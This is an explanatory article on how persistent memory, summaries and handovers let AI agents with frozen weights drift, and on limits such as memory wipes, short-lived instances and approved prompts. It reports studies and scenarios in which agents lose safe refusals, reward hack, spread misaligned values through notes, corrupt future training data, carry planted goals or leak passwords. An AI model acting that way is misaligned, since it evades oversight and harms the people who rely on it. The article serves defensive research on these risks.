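# Memory resets, short-lived instances and approved prompts as limits on drift in AI agents

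## What can still change when a model's weights are frozen?

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, in a loop until it finishes. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Developers normally *freeze* the weights, meaning they stop changing them, before they release a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual sequence with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code up to a cutoff date, freezes the weights, evaluates it for safety and capabilities, and deploys it. People then use the frozen CodeBot for months.

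An evaluation before release is informative about an agent's behavior months later only if people are still using what the developer tested. The weights have not changed, but many agents now also carry notes, instructions and supporting code from one day's work to the next, and these can change what an agent does. Such a change in behavior is *drift* if it lasts and nobody responsible for the agent approved it.

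Developers and safety researchers can limit drift by wiping an agent's memory at intervals, or by running only copies that are short-lived or carry nothing over. They can also restrict agents to prompts and supporting code that a responsible body has approved and signed, or review what agents store. These methods all act on the same mechanism, which is easiest to follow in one agent working on one project.

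### A coding agent over one month

Suppose a company has a coding agent work on its billing software for a month. The events are invented, but the agent works the way Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent.

Each time the programmer sits down to work, the software starts an *instance*, which is one running copy of the model. Each instance has its own *context*, the text that the model can read at that moment. Context is limited in length, and according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up. A *session* is one continuous piece of work, and every session begins with a fresh context. The *scaffold* (many developers say "harness") is the code around the model that fills the context, runs the tools and saves files. At the start of a session, it supplies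 the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before any request from the user. It also adds instruction files that people in the company have written and a file named MEMORY.md, with notes that earlier instances left for later ones. That file is *persistent memory*, information that an agent stores in one session and that later sessions can read.

On day 1 the agent edits some code and runs the project's tests. The billing tests fail because they need a database that is not running on this machine. The programmer is in a hurry and tells the agent to skip them. The agent commits the change and adds the line "billing tests fail locally, skip them before committing" to MEMORY.md. When the programmer closes the session, its context disappears, but the file stays on the disk.

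From then on, the scaffold copies the start of MEMORY.md (the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first) into the context of every new session on the project. On day 5 someone repairs the database, but nobody edits the note. On day 20 the programmer, who has forgotten the remark, asks for a change to how the software rounds refunds. The new instance's only record of day 1 is that one line. It edits the code, skips the billing tests and commits.

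A formula from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, shows where the difference enters. In slightly simplified notation, the agent draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution:

a ~ π(a | θ, I, o, m), where m = Retrieve(M, o)

Here θ stands for the weights, I for the system instruction, o for what the agent currently observes (including the user's request), M for the whole memory store and m for the part the scaffold retrieves. If the agent receives the refund request on the morning of day 1, m is empty, but if it receives the same request on day 20, m contains the line about the billing tests. The distribution over actions therefore differs between the two days, even though θ and I are identical. The note only shifts probabilities, so the day-20 instance might still run the tests. Anthropic describes memory files as context,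 not enforced configuration, and advises customers who need to block an action to use a script that the scaffold runs regardless of the model's output.

If the programmer deletes the line on day 19, the next instance starts with the same inputs as on day 1. This is a small *reset*, which returns all or part of an agent's state to an earlier known version. A *wipe* is a reset that empties the agent's memory.

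Other products handle the note differently. GitHub (2026) built a memory system, shared by several kinds of Copilot coding agent, so that they would no longer start each session from scratch. In the public preview that GitHub (2026) announced that January, memories expire after 28 days, and repository owners can review and delete them. A note from day 1 would therefore still be available on day 20. Copilot stores facts about a repository with citations to the supporting code, and the agent checks those citations against the current version before relying on a fact. This should catch a note about a function that no longer exists, but a note recording a habit, such as skipping certain tests, could well pass the check if the test files had not changed.

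Behaviour can also change when information drops out of the agent's context. A session that runs for hours outgrows its context, so the scaffold uses *compaction*, which replaces older context with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary keeps architectural decisions and unresolved bugs but leaves out redundant tool output, and the scaffold adds back the five files that the agent opened most recently. The project's main instruction file survives because the scaffold rereads it from the disk, but an instruction that the programmer typed into the conversation may not. If the programmer tells the agent on the morning of day 12 to ask before touching the customer payments table, and the summary omits this, the agent no longer has that restriction in the afternoon.

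Besides notes and summaries, lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and learned procedures can also persist between sessions, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026). A stored credential can keep giving access long after the user meant it to lapse. An agent can also reuse a procedure it learned from one success in a situation that the procedure does not fit. *Agent state* is everything outside the weights that shapes an agent's behaviour and can outlast a session, including memory, prompts, scaffold settings and working files. A *stateless* agent carries nothing from one session to the next, which Ding and colleagues point out makes it much easier to reason about. If its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised, the designer can conclude that it behaves well. The designer cannot conclude this about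 a persistent agent, because the cause of a problem may already be in its stored state.

### Drift, updates, learning and tampering

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour or aims that nobody responsible for the agent approved. A single odd answer is not drift because it does not last, and neither is an approved update, however large. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This was a large change to the agent's state, but it was not drift because Anthropic chose to make it.

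Ordinary learning is harder to distinguish from drift. When the agent records which command builds the project, no manager approves that note either. But the company accepted this sort of learning in advance when it left the memory feature on, and the note helps the agent do the job it already had. The billing note began in much the same way. It was accurate on day 1, and the programmer had asked for the behaviour. It became drift when the database came back and the agent kept treating a one-afternoon exception as a rule. The same note can be useful learning one week and drift another, which makes it hard to sort notes when an agent writes them.

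Tampering differs from drift in that an outsider intends the change. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent reads it and saves it as a note. Ding and colleagues warn that such a note can lie unused and take effect after the attacker's session has ended. The route through memory is the same as for the billing note, and some defences work against both tampering and drift. But keeping every attacker out does not stop drift, which is why *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats the two separately. Under "memory misevolution", it describes an agent that saves the interactions that earned good feedback, later retrieves those that resemble its current task, and uses them to guide its decisions.

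The word "misevolution" comes from Shao and colleagues (2025), who tested in *Your Agent May Misevolve* whether accumulating memory can make an agent less safe. They gave a self-improving coding agent a benchmark of requests for harmful software, first without memory and then with strategies distilled from its earlier work added to its context. They also simulated agents that could draw on records of past successes and failures. Agents with memory lost some of the safe behaviour they had learned in training, and some turned to reward hacking, which means chasing a good score in ways the user would not want. In the simulations, no model behaved unsafely without memory. In a customer-service scenario, the agent's safety held steady for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. Shao and colleagues conclude that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger the change. These constructed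 tests show that stored experience can weaken safe behaviour with no attacker and no change to the weights, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The sudden collapse also suggests that safe behaviour in a persistent agent's first few weeks doesn't guarantee safe behaviour later.

### What a freeze on weights covers

A *freeze policy* requires new approval before a given part of an approved AI system can change. Such policies already exist for weights as a commercial promise. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot. The company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and it gives each new version a new ID.

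Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can all change under the same ID, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Its promise does not cover the customer's own scaffold, prompts or notes at all.

How much room this leaves became clear in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights:

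- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It went back on this on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
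- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the agent's messages. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

Customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, saw no change. All three changes came from the developer's own releases, so this was not drift in the strict sense, though in the second case the company had approved the change but not the behaviour that followed. The cause hardly matters for judging what a freeze achieves, because a regulator or customer who had checked the weights every day that spring would have found no change. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first either.

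A model with frozen weights can still act on saved notes, so anyone who wants to predict its behavior has to read them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a deployed model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. On this account, the model only looks things up and cannot learn from its mistakes, because its weights do not change. That is a fair description of the weights, but it leaves out how the notes affect what the model does next.

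### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

The notes in the example concern tests and tools. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of the people responsible for it), argues that stored text can also affect an agent's values. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) reasons that developers will give agents memory because a worker who could never learn anything new on the job would be hard to employ. Herd expects this to remain true up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do.

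An agent's memory will hold some routine facts, such as which folder certain reports belong in, and some conclusions that the agent has reached by reasoning. Herd argues that a conclusion is worth storing only if it affects later action. Most such conclusions help the agent pursue its existing goals, but a few change what those goals mean in practice. Herd gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, and the new fact changed what that care required.

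Herd imagines an agent that stores the belief that "people" really includes some animals or some AI systems. Suppose training has made the model helpful, harmless and honest towards people. Saving the belief doesn't change that training, but the agent now applies all three values to a different set of beings. It might weigh a user's instruction to shut down another agent against the harm to that agent. Herd calls this a shift in the agent's functional or effective alignment.

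Useful learning is hard to separate from learning that shifts values, because both enter the agent's memory in the same way, as sentences the agent judged worth keeping. A rule against storing beliefs about ethics would miss a sentence about who counts as a person, which looks like a definition. A rule strict enough to catch that sentence would probably also block much of what makes memory useful. Herd regards preventing the harmful kind of learning as ideal but doubts that anyone can separate the two neatly.

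Herd names three techniques that could serve as memory: managing what stays in the context, retrieving stored text when it seems relevant, and fine-tuning (further training on new material). Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so freezing them still allows context management and retrieval, the two techniques that current products rely on.

Herd admits that the essay's evidence is thin. It is mainly anecdotes about chatbots that came to describe themselves as self-aware, perhaps with the help of a memory feature, and Herd had not examined these reports closely. Herd calls for experiments and suggests that simple text-based environments would be enough. One of the essay's premises was a forecast that has since come true. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but by July 2026 Claude Code was saving notes automatically. Anthropic had earlier encouraged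 users to save them by hand.

Herd thinks an agent that reflects on its values and stores the results might settle into something better or worse than its developers intended, and considers the outcome hard to predict. When a commenter proposed that most current alignment work will fail once systems can learn, Herd replied that the model remains central to the agent, so aligning it still matters a good deal. That work probably does not cover the gap between the model as trained and the agent after months of notes.

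### How a rare value might spread, and the case for less state

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes up Herd's concern and adds a mechanism. It describes a scenario in which many instances of one model share a long-term memory. Most of them behave well, but occasionally one reaches an unusual conclusion, for example that the company neglects the welfare of its AI systems, and leaves a prominent note so that later instances will care about this too. Some of these add their own notes, and a disposition that was rare at release becomes common. In the worst case, the instances coordinate against the company, for instance by corrupting the data that will train future models.

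An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to write persuasive notes to its successors, unlike one with no interest in the future. Over many rounds of writing and reading, selection would therefore tend to spread values that favor seeking influence, which are among the more dangerous ones. Tests before release might miss this process entirely, because auditors can fill a memory store with synthetic notes but cannot easily recreate the long chain of writing and selection of a real deployment.

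If a model was not badly misaligned at release, its developer can nearly always return it to that condition. Redwood Research therefore lists ways to make a deployment "more stateless". A developer can keep several independent memory banks, so that a value that develops in one can't spread directly to the others. It can run some instances without any memory. It canděelete long-term memory periodically, so that notes have less time to build on one another. If the model keeps training after release, the equivalent is to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The developer can also limit context, so that each instance reads less of what came before.

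The post also suggests asking the AI whether its memory shows signs of spreading values, repeating safety audits during deployment, adding a monitor that has no access to the shared memory, and keeping memory in readable text. It rates the first three as able to remove much of the risk with little loss of capability. It does not include the stateless measures in that group, presumably because they remove some of what makes memory useful.

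Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative". It knew of no clear concrete example and could not say whether misaligned values would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or continued training. The results of Shao and colleagues leave this question open, because stored experience made the agents in their tests less careful without any instance trying to influence its successors. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether a stored goal passes from one session to the next.

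The idea of a reset is older than language-model agents. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that acts on the world only by answering questions. One proposal was to reset the oracle between questions so that it could not use one answer to prepare for the next. They found that even a system this limited presents considerable difficulties. Resets are harder to apply to a coding agent than to an oracle because the agent leaves more behind. Even if its notes are wiped every night, the next instance can still read the code from the day before.

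Each of the current proposals covers a different part of an agent's state. The approval measure relies on an *approved set*, the collection of prompt and scaffold versions that a responsible body permits agents to run. An outsider could check that an agent has kept to this set by using *attestation*, which is cryptographic evidence from a computer about which software or text it is running.

| Measure | Part of agent state that it limits | In the coding example |
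|---|---|---|
| Periodic memory wipe | Persistent memory, by capping its age | The company empties MEMORY.md every Friday, and the day-1 note never reaches day 20 |
| Stateless or short-lived instances | Memory that passes between sessions, and the context that builds up within one | Each instance starts without notes and stops when its task ends |
| Approved and signed prompts and scaffolds | System prompt, instruction files and scaffold settings | The agent starts only with versions from the approved set |
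| Review of what agents store | The content of memory and working files | A reviewer sees the note about billing tests and deletes it or gives it an end date |

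## How does a periodic memory wipe limit drift, and how often should it happen?

A company that empties MEMORY.md every Friday removes harmful notes without having to identify them. On Monday the agent starts with the same weights and system prompt but no notes. The wipe removes even an entry that no reviewer would have picked out, such as the one-line remark about the billing tests. It also deletes useful notes, so the agent has to work out again how to build the project.

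A weekly wipe ensures that no note lasts longer than seven days. Bad notes can still appear, and an agent can act on them until the next wipe. How much the wipe protects depends on how often harmful notes appear, how much damage each one causes per day, and whether the wipe actually removes them.

### Four ways to clear a memory

A company can also clear less than the whole memory.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
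|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | Every entry in the memory store | Prompts, scaffold settings and any files outside the store |
| Expiry of single entries | Each entry that reaches a set age, or goes unused for a set time | Younger entries, including new copies of old ones |
| Rollback to a saved version | Everything that agents wrote after the save, good or bad | Everything in the saved version, including any bad entry already there |
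| Wipe that keeps a reviewed core | Every entry that no reviewer has approved | The approved entries, including any that have since become wrong |

Rollback works best when someone knows when the trouble began. If the programmer notices the skipped billing tests on day 20 and restores the copy from day 13, that also restores the note from day 1. Expiry can fail when an instance tidies its notes. On day 27, for example, it may merge several old notes into a new entry with a new date, which keeps the old content for another full expiry period.

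Keeping a reviewed core of memory through a wipe saves the agent from relearning everything. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the software protects a set of core facts and rejects any new entry that contradicts them. They concede that a strict check could also block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. A reviewed core therefore needs its own review date, because it would otherwise become the oldest and least questioned part of the memory.

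An operator can also repair a memory entry instead of deleting it. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that scores each stored entry for four kinds of risk and takes the highest score. A language model repairs an entry by rewriting it, with instructions to remove anything that would hijack a later task and to preserve harmless facts. Repair keeps far more than a wipe does, but it only works on entries that the scoring catches. The best cut-off score ranged from 0.033 to 0.093 across three benchmarks, so an operator would probably have to tune it for each kind of work.

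Switching memory off does not clear it. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced an off switch for whole repositories. When memory is off, Copilot stops storing and reading facts about the repository but keeps the existing ones. An administrator who turns the feature back on a week later should expect most of them to return.

### Evidence that stored text changes actions

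All of these methods assume that old memory entries affect what agents do. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent stores a passing interaction and later treats it as established knowledge. Several groups have now measured effects of this kind.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether facts about a user's private life would change an agent's professional decisions. They built 105 synthetic scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law, in which an agent has to choose the settings for a software tool. The agent's memory is empty, holds five or six neutral memories, or holds five or six that show a personal leaning such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, which has no bearing on the agent's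 choice between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before it merges a large product catalogue into a live system.

For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues listed the settings that matter to the task and counted how many moved from their no-memory value to a worse one:

degradation rate = (settings that got worse) / (settings that matter)

Across eight models, the biased memories produced average rates between 0.38 and 0.83. Neutral memories of the same length and format produced rates of 0.05 to 0.12, so the harm came from the content of the biased memories, not from the extra text itself. In one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories shifted the internal activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

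A small share of biased memories produced nearly the full effect, so removing most of them may achieve little. Sorting good memories from bad was also hard. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, where private life and work are cleanly separated, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. A full wipe avoids the sorting problem but also deletes the relevant memories.

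These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four attempts to make the drift as large as possible. They say the benchmark measures susceptibility, not how often drift happens in ordinary use. When they moved the biased memories to other scenarios, so that the wording no longer echoed the tool's settings, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as having settings of the vulnerable kind, and in follow-up tests the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one test, the agent changed a code project subject to health-privacy law from private to public.

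The benchmark compares memories at a single moment, but the case for scheduled wipes depends on whether risk grows as a memory gets older. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring that. It first shows why counting failures over time is misleading. An email agent working through a mailbox from the energy company Enron made more and more mistakes, but so did the same agent without memory, because the later emails were more sensitive.

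In one experiment, researchers varied only the agent's memory. They filled it with the first 200 interactions from a stream of office work, then the first 400, and so on, and tested the agent each time on the same 40 requests without saving its answers. A failure counted as memory-induced only if the same model handled the request safely without memory and the offending content could be traced to something stored. Typical failures were passing one patient's details to another or using an old address after it had been corrected.

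On two synthetic streams, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the failure rate climbed to roughly 0.3–0.5 for memory designs that keep entries for a long time and search them broadly. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that favours recent interactions. Shuffling the interactions left most of the upward trend in place, which points to the amount of stored material as the main cause. The rates are high partly because the requests had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same trend.

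Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. They kept the risky note the same and increased the harmless notes around it from nothing to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). As the memory grew, the agents exposed passwords and keys more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the problem. Clearing out harmless notes may therefore help too.

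This is good evidence for keeping memories short, and fairly good evidence for letting old entries expire, since a memory that favours recent entries behaves much like one that deletes old ones. It is weaker evidence for a scheduled wipe, because nobody in the experiment wiped a working agent's memory and tracked its behaviour afterwards.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also suggests that a memory wipe would reverse drift. Its coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful software when it had no memory. After three rounds of storing strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights did not change, so deleting the strategies should restore the original refusal rate. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to just 66.9%. These tests used a real agent on a benchmark.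 In the paper's simulated customer-service conversations, an unreasonable refund that earned the agent a high rating caused the sudden collapse.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) provides the only figures here on resets themselves, all from simulation. In 847 simulated workflows with several cooperating agents, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. One countermeasure sent work to the more stable agents and reset the drifting ones, clearing their context and restarting them from their original prompts. It reduced drift by 63%. However, simulated systems with an explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those relying on conversation history alone, and Rath suggests that such a memory can anchor behaviour. These figures depend on how the simulation models agents, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as a reason to choose one method over another.

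### Why repeated summarising makes age matter

An old entry may also have changed since an agent first wrote it. Many memory systems save space by replacing notes with summaries, and later summarise the summaries. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. In later versions of the note, the user likes spicy food, then loves very spicy food, and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Each rewrite loses a little detail, so the recorded preference changes without anyone deciding to change it.

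They measure this kind of drift as the distance in meaning between the current memory and an accurate record of what happened:

δ = 1 − similarity(current memory, accurate record)

If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries can reach T × ε. If the system checks its memory against the original records and corrects it after every N summaries, errors build up over at most N summaries, and the total stays near N × ε however long the agent runs. With a correction every 20 summaries, an agent that has made 1,000 summaries carries errors from at most 20 of them.

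The proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth. Lam and colleagues present the design as a concept and leave testing to others. A full wipe satisfies the assumption more easily because it removes every distorted fact, but it also removes the accurate ones.

### How often to wipe

The best interval between wipes depends on a trade-off, which the small model below illustrates. Its numbers are assumed, not measured.

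Suppose that a harmful entry appears on any given day with probability p = 0.002, or about once in 500 days, and stays until the next wipe. On day t after a wipe, the chance that the memory contains one is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Averaged over a cycle of T days, the share of days with a harmful entry is

share(T) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^T) / (pT)

For short cycles, a harmful entry is present on roughly pT/2 of days, because it appears on average halfway through a cycle. That is about 2.8% of days with a 28-day cycle and about 29% with a yearly one. Harmful entries appear equally often under both schedules but stay much longer under the yearly one.

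Wiping also has a cost. Let cL be the cost of relearning after each wipe, and h the cost of each day with a harmful entry in place. The average cost per day is then about

cL/T + hpT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

T = √(2cL / (hp))

If relearning after a wipe counts as a loss of 1 unit and a harmful entry causes a loss of 10 units a day, the best interval between wipes is √(2 / 0.02) = 10 days. The total loss is then about 0.2 units a day, compared with about 1.0 for a daily wipe, 0.3 for a 28-day cycle and 2.9 for a yearly one.

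Nobody has measured p for a deployed agent, but the square root in the formula limits the effect of a wrong guess. If harmful entries are four times as common as the company assumed, the best interval is half as long, and keeping the old one raises the total cost by only about a quarter. The formula also fits the gradual growth in risk that Al-Tawaha and colleagues observed, because if the expected daily damage rises steadily with the age of the memory, the average over a cycle is again proportional to T.

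Having to relearn after a wipe may be less of a drawback than it appears, because outdated memories can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. This suggests wiping memory after a large change to a project, such as a move to a new database, as well as on a regular schedule.

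Engineers have used timed restarts on ordinary software for decades. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018) traces the idea to work by Huang and colleagues in 1995. Long-running programs tend to reach states their designers did not foresee, and restarting from a clean state or a recent checkpoint postpones the resulting failures. Later researchers added lower-overhead partial restarts and calculated the best intervals between restarts, as *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) recounts. Expiring single entries in an agent's memory is roughly equivalent to a partial restart.

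This older work also shows where the square-root formula stops being useful. An engineer can base the schedule on the average time to failure when faults come with age. For attacks, the schedule must depend on how long a system can stay viable after a breach, according to *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*. The same distinction applies to agents. If a note leads an agent to skip tests, it does some damage every day, so it makes sense to measure the harm per day. But a note that leads it to publish a private codebase does most of its damage the first time an instance acts on it, and a wipe the following Friday would be too late to prevent that.

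Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, described a system that runs several copies of a service and restores each one at intervals, whether or not it seems faulty. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within one short window. Agents meet that condition less easily, because instances of one model that do similar work may well write the same bad note in the same week.

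### When the entry comes back

The model's assumption that a wipe ends the entry's influence fails if a copy exists elsewhere. The agent may have written the instruction to skip the billing tests into a project file or code comment, where a later instance reads it and saves it to memory again.

Let s be the chance that a harmful entry survives a wipe because a copy exists elsewhere. With a 28-day cycle and s = 0.5, harmful entries are present on about 8% of days in the long run, compared with 2.8% when s = 0. With s = 0.9 the figure is about 35%, which is worse than a yearly wipe that leaves nothing behind. A company whose agents write to many places may therefore gain more by finding the copies than by wiping more often. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to pursue unwanted goals and removed their memory tool. A later, normally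 prompted agent still carried out the goal in 11% of runs, because the first agent had written it to a file. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists verifying that deleted content is gone as one of the field's main gaps.

The entry can also come back even if no copy survives the wipe. A wipe leaves the weights and the task unchanged, so the same circumstances may lead the agent to write the same entry. If the billing database is still down on Monday, the tests will fail again, the programmer may again say to skip them, and the agent will record that. If the entry returns two days after each wipe, it is present 80% of the time with a 10-day cycle and 93% with a 28-day cycle. Keeping it out would require a wipe at least every two days, and the agent would then spend much of its time relearning.

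In the refund case, too, a wipe removes the lesson that refunds earn good ratings, but customers still reward refunds, so the agent can learn it again. Rath likewise found in simulation that drift resumed after an intervention unless someone kept managing its causes. To keep drift from returning, someone has to repair the database or change what earns a good rating. A note that keeps returning after wipes can help locate the cause.

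### GitHub Copilot's 28-day rule

GitHub Copilot is a widely used product whose memories expire. The 28-day limit from the January 2026 launch still applied in March, when GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). GitHub's later documentation describes a different rule, under which Copilot deletes a fact or preference that has gone unused for 28 days. The timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry.

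The change makes sense for a company that wants to keep useful knowledge, since memory had raised the share of the coding agent's proposed changes that developers accepted. The original design also favored keeping useful memories, as GitHub's engineers encouraged agents to store a useful memory again after checking it, to refresh its date.

The later rule, however, is a much weaker limit on drift, because an entry that sessions use often can last indefinitely. If each use restarts the timer and an entry has a one-in-ten chance of being used on any day, it lasts about six months on average. With a one-in-five chance, it lasts about seven years. The rule removes unused entries, which were doing little harm, and keeps those that influence the agent most. The design by Lam and colleagues has the same property, because it measures an entry's age from the last time the agent successfully retrieved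 it.

Copilot has to compensate by checking each fact against the code. GitHub tested this check by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions in every test case and stored corrected versions. This is strong evidence that the check works for facts that can be compared with the code, but not that it works for habits such as skipping the billing tests.

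Copilot checks personal preferences less strictly. According to GitHub, it stores them with references that may include quotations from the user, and uses its "best judgment" to decide whether one still applies. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, models often made this judgement badly. Deleting preferences at a fixed age, even if they had been used recently, would restore a firm limit where validation is weakest, but users would have to restate them from time to time.

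### Losing warnings, corrections and evidence

A wipe deletes good entries along with bad ones, including some that protect the agent. Das and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a later session recognised a planted goal as malicious and added a warning to the memory, after which agents stopped pursuing the goal. Wiping both the goal and the warning would have left the agent no worse off, unless a copy of the goal had survived in a file, where the next instance would have read it without the warning.

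Wipes also erase useful corrections, which are more common than warnings. If an agent has learned that a command in the project's manual deletes live data, it will trust the manual again after a wipe. It is better to move such lessons out of memory before the wipe, by correcting the manual or adding them to a reviewed core. This takes someone's time every cycle, which should be counted as part of the effort of relearning.

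A wipe also deprives investigators of evidence. To explain why an agent skipped the billing tests on day 20, they need the note, its date and the session that wrote it. If the company emptied the file that Friday, their only evidence is the agent's actions. A wipe could even help conceal misconduct by an employee or by an agent that can trigger wipes itself.

The company can meet this objection by copying the memory, before each wipe, to an archive that agents have no permission to open. Something similar already exists for Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which is a different product from GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) explains that an organisation can have Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, keep earlier versions of edited or deleted memories for a set period. The append-only log that Lam and colleagues propose would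 serve the same purpose, but only if agents cannot read it directly, since they could otherwise still find deleted instructions there.

An archive keeps personal details that a user may have wanted to erase, so it needs limits on access and a deletion date. The agent also still has to relearn what it lost. But an archive would let a company count the harmful entries that appeared in each cycle and measure how long each one lasted. The company could then replace the guess of p = 0.002 with a measured value and use it to set the interval between wipes.

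## Do short-lived instances stay separate from one another?

A company can wipe an agent's memory after every task by starting a new instance for each task and destroying it afterwards. On the billing project, the scaffold would create a *container*, a closed-off working environment on a computer, and copy the current code into it. It would start an instance there with a fresh context and credentials that expire within a few hours, even if nobody cancels them. The instance would change how the software rounds refunds, submit the new code and stop. The scaffold would then delete the container, including any notes the instance made in it.

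This design starts every task with no retrieved memory (m in the formula for an agent's next action). But the action also depends on what the agent observes while it works (o). If those observations include text that an earlier instance wrote, the earlier instance can influence the new one even after the scaffold has deleted the earlier one's container.

### Handovers and summaries

Suppose the refund change is too large for one instance. The first does part of the work and writes a page of notes for the second, which does more and writes notes for a third. Each runs for only an hour or two, but if the first writes that the billing tests are not worth running, the others may all skip them. An error or an unwanted aim can therefore last as long as the chain of instances does.

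A small model with assumed numbers shows the difference. Let q be the chance that an instance picks up an unwanted aim by itself, and r the chance that it takes over such an aim from a predecessor that had one. Among separate instances, the share with the aim stays at q. Far along a chain, it settles at

share = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

Faithful handovers help a chain of instances get work done, but they also preserve its mistakes. If q = 0.001 and r = 0.99, about 9% of instances in the chain have the aim, compared with 0.1% of separate instances. If r = 0.5, the share in the chain is 0.2%.

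Compaction creates the same kind of chain inside a single session. A run that lasts for days may consist of many short-lived contexts, but each begins with a summary of the one before, so the run as a whole is long-lived for the purposes of drift.

The summaries also lose some kinds of information more than others. *What Compaction Destroys* measured how well safety rules survived compaction in 20 production agent configurations. Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 preserved 53% of them. Compaction shortens rules and logs of past events at the same rate, but only rules need their exact wording to stay enforceable. A goal probably survives rewording better than a rule. "Get this change accepted" means much the same after five paraphrases, while "never touch the payments table without asking" can easily become "be careful with payments". If so, a long chain of summaries could preserve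 an agent's goal but lose the limits on how it may pursue it.

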